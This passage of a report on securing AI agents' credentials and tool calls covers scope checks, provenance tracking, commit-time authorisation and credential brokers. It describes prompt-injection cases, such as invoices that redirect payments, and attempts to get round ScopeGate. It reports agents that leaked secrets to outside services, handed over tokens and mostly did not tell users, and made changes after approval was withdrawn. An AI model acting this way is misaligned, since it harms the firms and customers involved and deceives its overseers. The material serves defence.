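The absence of harmful actions is convincing evidence that a correct restriction works even after an attacker has persuaded the model. The absence of wrongful refusals is less informative, because the researcher wrote each list to fit its scenario and an owner might write a worse one. After a refusal, the models took a permitted action or stopped safely in 54% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, but Hagverdiyev didn't check whether they finished the user's task. A small additional test on AgentDojo also measured task completion. With broad permissions, attacks succeeded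 in 11 of 24 runs and the agent completed 5 tasks. With restricted permissions, no attacks succeeded in 24 runs and the agent completed 6 tasks.

These restrictions were much narrower than a work key. A work key, which has no payment or management permissions, would have stopped the forbidden payments but could still have allowed the agent to delete a file or email a secret. In this respect it resembles Noyan's role limit, which removed 27.9% of the points and denied only 2% of tasks something they needed. The 27.9% figure may understate the value of excluding payments, because Noyan weights the riskiest permissions only three times as heavily as the safest. Losing the ability to pay its staff would harm a small firm far more than three leaks of an internal web page.

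A fixed rule can still block legitimate tasks if it removes a permission that ordinary work requires. Noyan also tested bans on dangerous combinations, such as reading uploaded files and sending web requests. Applied to the role limits without the classifier, these bans removed 11.5–13.6% of the points in three departments and blocked 6–31% of their legitimate tasks. The data department lost 28 of its 90 tasks. All 28 needed web requests and none needed uploaded files, but the department's role allowed both, so the rule removed web requests. Excluding payments would similarly block a job that exists to pay suppliers.

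The two approaches can work together. If the owner has already excluded payments and management, the classifier can grant other permissions more freely, and fewer tasks will fail. Noyan's design also has a mode that records what the classifier would have refused without blocking it. An owner could run the job in this mode for a month, count the tasks that would have stopped, and decide whether the extra protection is worth the interruptions.

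## Audits and tests of misuse within granted permissions

A job can misuse its permissions even when they fit its task exactly. Suppose the owner of the bookkeeping firm also has the nightly job email reminders to customers who are late in paying, and gives the work key a scope for sending messages. One night a supplier's invoice arrives with a hidden instruction to put a new bank account number in every reminder. The job then sends twelve reminders to real customers, all within its permissions and all listing the attacker's account for payment.

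The accounting service accepts these requests, as it accepts a false ledger entry, because a scope check doesn't examine the values in a request. The check also handles each request separately, so it can't stop the job from sending a reminder before recording a payment that arrived that evening. The check can't determine where a value came from either, because the service receives an account number as the same kind of string whether it came from the owner's settings or a supplier's PDF.

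### What agent frameworks check by default

Other software could check the values before the request goes out, such as the framework, the ready-made code that many developers use to connect a model to its tools. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit to see whether each framework compares the values in a model's proposed call with a rule and refuses the call if it can't reach a decision.

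None of them does so by default. LangChain looks up the tool by name, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs it. Developers can attach callback functions, but the value a callback returns is not guaranteed to block the call. LlamaIndex checks that the tool exists and passes on the model's arguments. The Stripe toolkit limits which actions are available and relies on the permissions of a restricted key. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, customer or payment the model supplies.

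To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic connected LangChain to a simulated merchant, with one tool for changing the payout account and another for issuing refunds. The test used a fixed output in place of a manipulated model. The output contained a call to change the payout account to `acct_ATTACKER_999`, and LangChain made the change. Mellafe Zuvic then sent the same call through ScopeGate, a program that checks each call against the operator's rules. The only approved account was `acct_MERCHANT_001`, so ScopeGate refused the call and the payout account did not change. A companion test found the same gap in LlamaIndex.

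Mellafe Zuvic treats these findings as documented design choices that leave the check to the developer, and reports no vulnerability in any product. The audit covers only public code, and the approval rules Stripe enforces on its own side could still stop a refund that the toolkit forwards.

### ScopeGate's five checks

Suppose the firm has another job that answers complaints and can issue refunds. A customer has paid an €80 invoice twice, and the model proposes `issue_refund` with payment P-318 and the amount €80. ScopeGate makes its checks in this order:

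1. Scope: the operator's policy must list the tool. It lists `issue_refund`, so the call continues. A misspelled or newly discovered tool would fail here.
2. Authorisation: some arguments may take only approved values. The policy lists this customer's payments, including P-318. Another customer's payment would fail.
3. Money ceiling: the amount must be a finite number between zero and the ceiling, here €100.
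4. Idempotency: the job's trusted software must have supplied an idempotency key, a unique code that lets a payment service recognise a repeated request. Otherwise, a model stuck in a loop could issue the same refund many times.
5. Default deny: ScopeGate allows the call only if it has passed every check. An error during checking counts as a refusal.

The customer gets the €80. A customer who had paid only once and invented the complaint would get it too, because every value in that request would also be within the rules. The published procedure keeps no running total, so ten refunds of €80 for ten listed payments would pass if each had its own idempotency key. Something else, such as the payment service, would have to enforce a daily limit.

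The rules protect the firm only if the model can't influence them. Mellafe Zuvic forbids any rule that comes from a model's output, even one drafted before the job began, because an injection that corrupts the call could also corrupt the rule. Progent, in which a language model writes the rules from the user's request, wouldn't meet this standard.

Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate with 48 fixed attempts to get round it, including invisible characters, look-alike letters, altered tool names and odd numerical values. None succeeded. A language model, GLM-5.2, then attacked it for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 of the model's unauthorised attempts. The other rounds produced nine malformed requests and two harmless ones. In a separate test with two models, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate requests.

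These results are encouraging, but they come from a small set of simulated payments, and the person who designed the control also tested it. A more persistent attacker might find a weakness that GLM-5.2 missed. Ten legitimate requests are especially weak evidence of how much ordinary work ScopeGate would block. If it wrongly refused a quarter of ordinary requests, it would still allow all ten about 6% of the time, since 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056.

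### How often models attempt a forbidden call

The value of such a check depends partly on how often models propose calls they shouldn't make. In a companion test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic placed instructions in material the models read and presented the forbidden action as a step needed to finish the user's task. The 12 low-cost models attempted the action at a mean rate of 0.603, compared with 0.189 for the 15 flagship models. Rates also varied widely within each group. GPT-4o mini attempted the action every time, while a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. These rates count proposals, and the test software prevented any real harm.

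The wording of the hidden text had a large effect. Mistral Large attempted the action in 2.7% of trials when the text simply demanded it, and in 45.9% when the text made it look like part of the task. The low-cost group's results are relevant to jobs like nightly bookkeeping, because a firm that processes many documents has a reason to choose a cheap model. However, Mellafe Zuvic infers this use from the models' prices and has no data on which models companies run.

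Developers' own tests of newer models give lower figures. In OpenAI's results from August 2026, instructions hidden in material such as emails, webpages and files succeeded in 2.94% to 3.77% of attempts, depending on the version of GPT-5.6, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In October, OpenAI reported 97.13% robustness against such attacks for GPT-6 Sol (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test, but also that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Each developer used its own attacks, so the figures don't show whose model is safer.

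An attacker can also try more than once. If attempts were independent, 24 of them against GPT-6 Sol would have about an even chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.9713²⁴ ≈ 0.50.

Attempts probably aren't independent, because some attacks fail however often the attacker repeats them. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 99% after 25 attempts, but it was only 78.6% after 200. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. A firm therefore can't assume that a developer's average applies to its own job, and even a 3% success rate is too high if the model's resistance to attacks is the only protection for the firm's bank account.

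### Checking earlier steps and the origin of values

ScopeGate judges each call by itself. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a system that also considers what the job has already done and where important values came from. AgentCap stands between the model and its MCP servers and works as follows:

1. The model proposes a call and declares its purpose.
2. A policy engine checks that the tool is known, the purpose is allowed, the necessary earlier steps have happened and the call wouldn't create a forbidden combination of permissions. It also checks the origin of protected values and the agent's recent record.
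3. If every check passes, the engine issues a signed token for that action and resource, with a short lifetime and a limited number of uses.
4. A gateway verifies the token and forwards the call.

In the sample banking policy, the agent must have permission to read the balance before it can get permission to send money. The transfer token works once and expires after 30 seconds. Checking the declared purpose adds little protection by itself, because a manipulated model can output any purpose the policy accepts.

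The check on origin, which resembles IntentCap's, is more useful. The policy treats the user's instructions and selected fields in the firm's own records as trusted, and free text from documents as untrusted. AgentCap records the values that each source supplies. It allows a payment if the owner names the account and the supplier's invoice shows the same number, but refuses the payment if the number appears only in the invoice.

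The same rule could stop the false reminders, because the attacker's account number came only from an invoice. But an email is usually one block of text that includes the number, so the owner would have to make the account number a separate field before a policy could protect it.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another collection of simulated attacks. The table shows percentages without and with AgentCap, and its last column shows the loss when nobody attacked.

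| Test and model | Successful attacks | User tasks completed under attack | Loss on ordinary tasks, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63 → 5.09 | 73.61 → 74.88 | 3.1 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23 → 0.00 | 75.68 → 75.04 | 7.2 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24 → 8.63 | 74.10 → 62.24 | 11.7 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95 → 0.00 | 72.96 → 65.37 | 5.9 |

These results are good evidence that checks on values and earlier steps stop many attacks that use permitted tools. The checks also caused between 3 and 12 more failures per 100 ordinary tasks. Each result comes from a single run, and GPT-5.4 ran with its reasoning turned off, so its rate without protection may not be typical. The researchers wrote the AgentDojo policies from the tool descriptions and the users' tasks, then left them unchanged during the tests. An owner who doesn't know the tasks in advance would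 probably write a less suitable policy.

Some attacks on GPT-4o still succeeded because the policy didn't protect the argument the attacker had chosen, or because a value arrived through an unlabelled field. Others only aimed to make the model write something to the user, which AgentCap doesn't check.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also retested Progent with GPT-4o. Progent completed 59.64% of user tasks under attack, compared with 74.88% for AgentCap. Its generated rules often allowed only the values that the model had expected, so they blocked legitimate calls that used other values. Shi and colleagues had found that Progent caused almost no drop in completed tasks on an earlier version of AgentDojo, so a defence's effect on task completion can vary considerably between tests.

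AgentCap scores each agent's recent behaviour, and an attacker who couldn't steal anything could still use that score to stop a firm's payments, with a line of text that provokes one refused call. An agent starts at 0.8, and each refused call multiplies its score by 0.7. A third refusal in a row leaves it at 0.274, and AgentCap then revokes all the agent's permissions. This contains an agent that keeps trying forbidden actions. But the sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for sending money, so a single refusal, which lowers the starting score to 0.56, blocks transfers. Each normal outcome closes only 1% of the gap to a perfect score, so the agent would need 79 of them before it could send money again.

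### Approvals that no longer hold

A request that was correct when the job prepared it can be wrong by the time the service carries it out. Suppose the owner reads a payment reminder at six in the evening and approves it for sending at three the next morning. If the customer pays at eight that evening, the reminder is wrong, but it still passes a scope check and a comparison with the approved values because the recipient, text and key haven't changed.

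Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes *commit-time authorization*, which checks permission in the same indivisible step that makes the change permanent. For the reminder, this would require that:

- the owner's approval is still in force;
- the facts behind it, such as the unpaid balance, haven't changed;
- any earlier step, such as importing the night's bank transactions, is complete;
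- the recipient and text are exactly the ones the owner approved;
- nobody has cancelled the task that the reminder belongs to.

All this evidence must belong to the same approval. Suppose the owner approves version 7 of a reminder email. The job then adds a late fee, creating version 8, which the owner also approves. The owner later finds that the fee is wrong and withdraws the approval of version 8, but the approval of version 7 remains live. If the software checks separately whether a live approval exists and whether an approval matches the current version, both checks will pass and it will send the email, although no live approval covers version 8.

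Santos-Grueiro used the proof checker Lean to prove that a service following these rules makes no protected change without one complete, current justification. The proof assumes that every such change passes through the check and that the policy lists every relevant fact.

Deployed products have had related flaws. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 security advisories for the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code, covering flaws that the vendors have since fixed. In 12 cases, the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running a command with arguments that the approval screen had hidden. In the other five, an approval stayed valid after a relevant change. For example, after a user approved a script, OpenClaw would still run it even if somebody had since rewritten it. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so the sample doesn't show how common such flaws are in general.

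To test whether models notice such changes by themselves, Santos-Grueiro gave five of them 18 tasks. The prompt said that the model could make changes only while approval and its conditions still held. During each task, the owner withdrew approval or changed a condition. The table shows how many of 36 runs ended with an unauthorised change when the service made no final check.

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
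|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

The figures for Fable 5 exclude runs that Anthropic's safety filter refused. A notice helped every model, but most models seldom used a tool that would have told them about the change. Without a signal, no model could have detected every withdrawal, because the ordinary tools didn't show all of them. No unauthorised change went through when the service checked permission as it made the change. This result follows from the design, because the service and the scoring used the same rule.

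Ordinary measures of success can hide this kind of misuse. Santos-Grueiro added a withdrawal of approval to three customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench. Four models completed every run after the withdrawal, and the official scorer gave them full credit for changes that were no longer approved.

Adding a human approval step to a framework doesn't solve this problem either. LangChain offers such a step, but doesn't check the approval or the record again when the tool runs. In tests where something relevant changed while a request was waiting, LangChain applied all 28 writes. With Santos-Grueiro's addition, it refused all 28 in matching runs.

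The extra check added less than a millisecond on average to a request that took about 50 milliseconds in total. Unnecessary refusals are a larger problem. When an approval depended on the version of a whole record, a change to an unrelated field invalidated it. When 16 workers tried to write to the same record with approvals for the same version, only one in 16 writes succeeded, because the successful write changed the version and invalidated the other approvals. The firm could avoid much of this by tying each approval to one ledger entry instead of the whole ledger.

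Another compromise is needed when one service records approvals and another sends the email. The approval service can issue a short-lived reservation that permits this exact email once, but the owner can't withdraw permission until the reservation expires. Saltzer and Schroeder objected to reusing earlier checks for the same reason, so the reservation should last only as long as the email service needs.

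### Leaks through permitted messages

Checks on values and approvals mostly protect against wrong changes and do less to stop the job from revealing data. Cross cites EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which hidden instructions could extract data without any action by the user. Data in a draft invoice leaks only if the owner sends the draft. Once the bookkeeping job can send emails itself, an injected instruction could make it email the firm's balance to an outside address, or include one customer's prices in another customer's reminder, before the owner sees anything.

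Tracking where data comes from stops the leak to an outside address fairly well. If the policy protects the recipient field and the attacker's address appears only in an invoice, AgentCap blocks the email. The reminder with another customer's prices is harder to stop, because its recipient is a real customer and the prices come from the firm's own records, which the policy treats as trusted. Trusted data can still be secret, so the software needs a second kind of label that specifies who may receive each value.

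Such a system would label the bank balance "internal" when the job reads it, attach that label to anything the job derives from it, and check the label against the recipient before sending a message. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao name CaMeL, Fides and RTBAS as systems that use origins and security labels to control information flow.

It is difficult to decide what the model derived from the balance. A cautious system labels everything the model writes after reading the balance as internal. This catches every leak through the model's text, but it also blocks every reminder written afterwards. A more permissive system searches the message for the balance itself, but the model can evade that search by writing the figure in words or rounding it. Rewording doesn't help an attacker in the same way with a protected recipient, because AgentCap refuses any address it can't find in trusted material.

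AgentCap also lets an operator forbid combinations of permissions, such as reading sensitive data and contacting outsiders in the same session. Its analysis tool lists the combinations that remain possible. For a customer-service policy with eight permissions, the tool examined all 28 pairs and found that the policy prohibited six, and that no remaining pair combined sensitive data with outside communication. The rule must also cover what the job read earlier in the session, because a balance stays in the model's prompt after the token for reading it has expired.

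This ban would stop the bookkeeping job from sending reminders, because the job needs the bank transactions to see who has paid. The owner could have the job produce only a list of overdue invoice numbers and let an ordinary program write the emails from a fixed template. The program would take the customer's address, the amount due and the firm's account number from the firm's records. A manipulated model could still remind the wrong customers, but it couldn't choose any of the text they receive.

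### Combining scopes with checks on each call

Mellafe Zuvic considers limits on tools and keys necessary but insufficient, because they don't distinguish the merchant's payout account from the attacker's. That argument is strongest when a job's useful operations are also its dangerous ones. For example, a refund job needs permission to issue refunds, so its key can't separate good refunds from bad ones. AgentCap stopped many attacks that used tools the agent legitimately had, which supports the same view.

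However, a check on each call has more parts that can fail. An early version of ScopeGate refused any amount greater than the ceiling, but it let through "not a number", a special computing value, because any size comparison with that value is false. Mellafe Zuvic found and fixed the bug during testing. Rules can also conflict. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's analysis tool showed that one of their policies could never allow an agent to delete a customer, because the required earlier steps conflicted with a forbidden combination.

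An attacker who takes over the job's software can skip any check inside it, so the check's location matters here too, as it does for Fintoc's approval forms. Mellafe Zuvic suggests that ScopeGate could also run in a central gateway, but tested it only inside the application. A gateway that also served as a credential broker would be harder to avoid, since a request that bypassed it would have no key. Santos-Grueiro excludes from the guarantee any changes that bypass the check.

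These checks can be useful even without a narrow key. ScopeGate blocked the false payout account even though the job had a tool for changing it. But a mistake in the rules does much less damage with a narrow key. If the bookkeeping firm forgets to protect an argument, a job with the work key might record a false expense, while a job with a full-access key might send the money.

The work key can also protect the data that the rules use. If the firm allows payments only to accounts in its supplier records, that rule works because the work key doesn't let the job change suppliers' bank details.

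The owner should therefore first remove every operation the job doesn't need, then add rules for the remaining operations whose misuse could do serious harm or be hard to reverse. A limit of one reminder per customer per week would be simple to write and would rarely block useful work. Ledger entries are harder to control, because a rule about amounts or accounts can't distinguish a genuine €480 invoice for office supplies from an invented one with plausible details. To do that, the firm needs a purchase order or delivery note that the job can't write.

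## Tests of keys that leak from a job or lie within its access

A narrow work key offers no protection if the job can find a payment key on the firm's computer. Checks inside the job's software don't stop a thief who copies the key and uses it from another machine. Most of the evidence on both weaknesses comes from small experiments and from companies that examined their own systems or sell protection against the problem.

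### Stronger keys in files the job can read

A *stray key* is a working credential that somebody left where it doesn't belong, such as in an old script or a shared settings file. Examples include the leftover payment key in the reach calculation and the token that the agent at PocketOS found.

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) reports an audit of nine agents in daily use at a healthcare technology company. A start-up file on one agent's machine contained 12 keys, including keys for GitHub and AWS. On two machines, any program could read the file that stored the agent's credentials. Six of the nine machines had no serious problem. The auditor, also an AI agent, fixed the four worst problems the same day. But it needed access to all nine machines, so an attacker who took it over could have collected the keys from them all.

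A job can also pick up keys it doesn't need when nobody is attacking it. TechRadar's *I leaked secrets* describes a coding assistant that the security company NordLayer monitored. The project's instructions sent the assistant to a settings file for a single access token, but the file also held production passwords and a token for the personnel system. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. When a new copy of the project lacked the file, the assistant read all the settings that the computer passes to its programs, which exposed more passwords.

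In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested how much removing a stray key helps. A small model tried to export records from a simulated service that had a diagnostic page. When the page showed a working key, the model exported the records in all 20 sessions. With the page removed, it failed in all 20. In a third set of sessions, the page showed a decoy key, and the service blocked anyone who used it. The model exported nothing, and the service blocked it in 19 of 20 sessions. Removing the real key was therefore enough to prevent the exports, and the decoy added a way to detect attempts to use a stray key.

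In a separate run, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but opened the diagnostic page, used the decoy it found there and lost its access. This happened once, with a small model, so it shows only that such a mistake is possible. Still, giving the bookkeeping job a work key doesn't guarantee that the job will use only that key.

Hiding keys from one of the job's tools may leave them visible to another. Microsoft (2026) found this problem in the Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent on software projects. The action could remove keys from the environment of any command the agent ran, but the agent's file-reading tool lacked this protection and could still read an Anthropic API key.

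### Agents that disclose their keys

Okta, which sells identity and login products, tested whether OpenClaw, an open-source agent, would reveal credentials it could reach (Kirk and Daly, 2026, *Phishing the agent*). The tests used several underlying models, and the results varied widely. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude models often recognised and refused suspicious requests, but researchers posing as an attacker who had taken over the user's messaging account still obtained a login token from one. Another agent handed over a token for an email account and then warned that the user should revoke it. An agent on a model without the usual safety training entered all its stored credentials into a website's enquiry form when told only to fill in the form.

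Kirk and Daly report individual cases without success rates, so their tests don't show how likely a leak is. An experiment by the company AE Studio, described in TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys*, does give rates. Coding agents had to repair a pricing service while guarding a secret token, and could visit a forum where other agents offered the solution in exchange for the token. Agents gave it up in 15% of 181 trials, compared with 2% on ordinary forums. GPT-6.1-Sol refused in all 50 of its trials, while two cheaper models accounted for much of the leakage. Only 8 of the 43 agents that handed over the token told their users without being asked, though all 43 admitted it when questioned.

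Choosing a better model therefore reduces the risk of disclosure considerably. But an agent's own report is a poor way to detect a leak, and a leaked key can cause damage long before anyone asks the agent about it.

### How a credential broker works

A job can't disclose a key that it never receives. Suppose the bookkeeping firm sets up a credential broker on a separate machine:

1. The owner stores the work key in the broker as a connection called "accounting". The connection's settings include one fixed destination, the accounting service's address, and the place in the request where the key belongs.
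2. The model proposes a ledger entry. The job's software prepares the request and names the connection, but includes no key.
3. The broker confirms that the request is going to the fixed destination, adds the work key and sends it.
4. The accounting service checks the key's scopes as usual. The broker passes the reply back to the job without the key.

The model holds no credentials, so a hidden instruction can't make it print them. If the instruction is to send a request to the attacker's website through the accounting connection, the broker doesn't attach the key.

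Kenney and colleagues tested these properties in September 2026 on Corvic Security Vault. All five authors work for Corvic AI, which makes the product. They ran code inside the product's closed environment, once with a connection to GitHub and once with a connection to FRED, a service for economic data. Before starting, they wrote down the result they expected from each of 16 probes in seven areas, and all 16 results matched.

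The most important test was a request to GitHub that succeeded even though the code that sent it had no credential. Without that success, the other results could have meant only that the environment had no working network. The researchers then searched for the key in the program's settings, in 12 common storage locations and in the request as the program saw it, and found nothing. The key also didn't appear in the responses from three websites that send back whatever they receive. OpenAI's interface reported missing credentials while the GitHub connection was active, so the broker hadn't sent GitHub's key to an unrelated service.

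The FRED connection failed because FRED requires the key in the web address, but the stored settings put it in a header. FRED rejected the request, and nothing leaked. Kenney and colleagues scored whether a connection worked separately from whether it was secure, so that a failure like this would count as neither a security pass nor a security failure. For the bookkeeping firm, the same mistake would leave the ledger empty in the morning but lose no money.

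The experiment is reasonable evidence that the product works as intended under ordinary conditions, but sixteen probes can't rule out rarer failures, and nobody attacked the system. The researchers also didn't test redirects, in which a website tells the sender to repeat a request at another address. If a broker followed a redirect with the key still attached, the key could reach a destination the owner never approved.

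### Why a broker does little about excessive permissions

Kenney and colleagues also rated eight threats with and without the broker. They multiplied each threat's likelihood by its impact, both on a scale from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. The ratings are the researchers' own judgments, not measurements from the experiment.

The scores for finding the secret where the job runs and for sending it to the wrong service both fell from 20 to 4. The score for an over-privileged connection fell only from 20 to 15, leaving it the highest of the eight, because the broker changes who holds the key but not the key's permissions at the service. If the owner stores a full-access key in the broker, a manipulated job can't read that key but can ask the broker to pay an attacker. The broker adds the key to the request, and the accounting service accepts the request.

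A broker therefore complements a narrow key and can't replace it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* argues that a narrow key can't replace a broker either. In an early version of Anthropic's hosted agent service, code that the model wrote ran in the same container as the credentials. An attacker who got those tokens could have started new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered narrowing the tokens, but decided that this assumed limits on what the model could do with a narrow token, and that those limits might not hold as models improved. It instead moved the tokens out of the code's reach. This supports adding a broker, but it is a weak reason to leave the key broad, because a more capable model can also do more through the broker.

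### Lifetime, machine binding, brokers and clean-up

A token that expires quickly limits how long a stolen copy is useful. When the security company GitGuardian retested keys from public code that had been valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026). Expiry has to be very quick to stop an automated thief. In a case that Microsoft disclosed, an attacker's agent searched public code, found a working secret and began copying protected data within five minutes. If a token lasts 15 minutes, a thief that fast still has up to ten minutes to use it. A short lifetime also helps little if the job stores the token in the same place as a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for getting new access tokens.

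The usual way to bind an access token to a job is a standard called DPoP, which *AI Identity* (2026) describes. The job's software creates a public key and a private key. The login server ties the token to the public key, and the software signs every request with the private key. A thief must copy both the token and the private key to use the token, so binding it to one machine requires hardware that never releases the private key.

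Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, proposes such a system for agents, in which a security chip holds the private key and a separate program decides when to sign. Ganesan hasn't built a full version, so nobody has measured how well it works. On most desktop computers, the chip can't identify which program has asked for a signature, so malicious software on the firm's own computer might get requests signed without copying the key.

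Binding also doesn't protect against manipulation, because the manipulated job is the rightful holder. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) states formally that binding restricts who may present a credential but doesn't stop a program with several credentials from using the wrong one for a request, which is the confused deputy problem.

Deleting the text of a stray key can leave older copies behind, so the owner has to check which programs still depend on the key and then revoke it at the service. GitGuardian planted nine credentials in a simulated code repository, some in old versions and side branches. In every run in which the attacking agent investigated the repository, it found eight of them, including one that a developer had supposedly deleted in the next version.

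The table compares the four protections for the bookkeeping job.

| Protection | A thief who copies the job's key | A manipulated job | A payment key in an old file | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short lifetime | Can use it until it expires | No change; the job gets new tokens | Still usable | The service must issue short-lived tokens |
| Binding to a machine | Can't use it elsewhere | No change | Still usable | The service must check signatures |
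| Broker | Finds no key in the job | Can't reveal the key, but can use it | Still usable unless the network blocks direct requests | Another system to run, and a delay on each request |
| Removing stray keys | No change for the work key | Loses access to the stronger key | Gone | Repeated searches, and programs that may break |

A small firm should remove stray keys first. This needs no support from the accounting service, and it is the only one of the four that restores the limit on what the job can access. The firm also has to repeat it regularly, because people keep making new copies. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed secrets, counted 24,008 secrets in public MCP configuration files and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. Some set-up guides tell developers to paste keys into those files.

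The choice between a broker and short-lived tokens depends mostly on the service. In *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, an individual's proposal for an internet standard, Hartman (2026) prefers short-lived tokens where a service can issue them, because the agent can then contact the service directly. If a service accepts only permanent keys, as many small accounting services probably do, Hartman's broker adds the key to each request before forwarding the request to the service.

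### A broker as a confused deputy

The main objection to brokers is that they put many keys in one place. An attacker who breaks into the broker gets all of them, while one compromised job might have exposed only two or three. Hartman rates this the most serious threat to the design and cites the March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a program that holds companies' keys for many model providers.

A broker can also do harm without anyone breaking into it. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, warns that a broker becomes a confused deputy if it attaches credentials to any request an agent makes. Suppose the firm's email and bookkeeping jobs use the same broker, and an attacker manipulates the email job into naming the "accounting" connection in a request. If the broker doesn't distinguish between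 the two jobs, it adds the work key, and the email job can read the firm's bank transactions.

Thakker's first remedy is a separate identity for each agent. The broker can then refuse the email job's request, and its log shows which job made the request. In the reach calculation, every connection a job may name counts as a key it holds. The second remedy is a list of allowed destinations, which keeps keys and data away from unknown addresses. Thakker acknowledges that a request to an approved address can still carry stolen data in the address itself, and that approving a platform doesn't make everything people post there trustworthy.

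Neither remedy protects the stored keys if someone takes over the broker. Hartman would split the broker into one part that decides whether to allow a request but has no access to keys, and another that handles keys but acts only on signed decisions from the first. An attacker who broke into the first part would then get no keys. The second part still has to hold a key in memory briefly to use it, a risk Hartman accepts as unavoidable.

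The objection is strongest against a broker that runs on the same computer as the job. Thakker notes that this placement only moves the secret, since an attacker who controls the computer may be able to read the broker's storage too. Keeping the keys together is easier to justify when the broker runs on a separate, well-protected machine, because the firm has one place to guard and can revoke access there. The firm must still make the broker the only route to the service. Hartman recommends network rules that block direct requests from the job. Without them, a manipulated job that finds an old payment key can contact the accounting service directly, and nothing unusual will appear in the broker's log.

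## Surveys and incident reports from organisations that run agents

Surveys and incident reports cover credentials that companies chose for their own reasons, often in a hurry, rather than ones researchers chose for an experiment. This evidence is closer to ordinary use but harder to trust, because staff may not know what their agents can access and companies decide which failures to publish.

### How agents get their credentials

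In a 2026 survey, 40% of developers said they give agents access that stays in place after the task ends. *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) reports the results for 1Password, which sells software for managing passwords and other credentials. The survey was conducted online in late May and early June among 1,000 full-time employees of US firms with at least 250 staff, half in IT or security and half in software development or engineering.

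The survey also asked about *non-human identities*, which are accounts and credentials that software uses, such as API keys. Of all respondents, 27% said their company had had a security incident or breach from a non-human identity with too many privileges, as did 33% of developers who use AI agents. Neither figure is limited to incidents that agents caused, because the question also covered ordinary scripts and integrations. The figure may be higher for developers who use agents because their companies run more software of every kind.

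In the survey, 64% of respondents mixed secure and insecure methods of handling secrets. Respondents could choose several answers, and 60% kept secrets in a dedicated vault, 30% stored them in settings files, 25% wrote them directly into code and 23% sent them to colleagues by chat or email.

Restricting credentials also causes problems. The most common complaint, from 38% of respondents, was an outage or delay caused by a credential issue such as expiry. One network administrator described a major outage after an agent used an expired credential that nobody was tracking. Even so, 47% of respondents said they would need credentials that expire after each task before they could confidently use agents more.

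If the 500 or so developers were a random sample, the margin of error on the 40% figure would be about four percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 500) ≈ 0.043.

But people who join online survey panels aren't a random sample, and the formula can't correct for that. Respondents can also report only what they have noticed. Of those surveyed, 71% said their company couldn't fully see which agents were using credentials, so their answers about what agents access are partly guesses. 47% of developers said an agent had taken an unintended action after following instructions in untrusted content. Some of them may have mistaken an ordinary error for an attack, and other developers may have missed a real one.

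1Password benefits if readers find the results alarming, but other surveys also suggest that safeguards are patchy. According to ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates*, the security training organisation SANS found that 74% of organisations deploy AI systems that need credentials. No single safeguard, such as approvals or audit trails, was in use at more than 40%.

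*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) draws on the introductory documentation of 5,205 MCP projects on GitHub rather than survey responses. Skverer works for Astrix, which sells security for non-human identities. The team used a language model to classify the credentials each project used. About 30% of the projects were not real servers. Of the rest, 53% relied on static API keys or access tokens and 8.5% used OAuth. In another 26.4%, the documentation mentioned credentials but the model couldn't identify the type.

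The main result would hold even if every server in the uncertain group used OAuth, because OAuth's share would still be only 34.9%. However, the sample favours popular projects, and the documentation doesn't show how many companies run each server. More importantly, a static key can still have narrow permissions. The bookkeeping job's work key could have no expiry date and still be unable to make a payment. Skverer also tried to separate sensitive tools from harmless ones, but the model couldn't reliably distinguish them using the documentation.

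Developers often have little choice but to use API keys. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that the Model Context Protocol added OAuth in March 2025, but many of the services that MCP servers connect to don't support it, so users have to supply API keys instead. Okta's *Threat Research* found that three in four plugins for Microsoft Security Copilot, an assistant for security staff, accept a long-lived API key. Administrators typically create these keys under user or service accounts, which often have broad access.

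### Agents that deleted live databases

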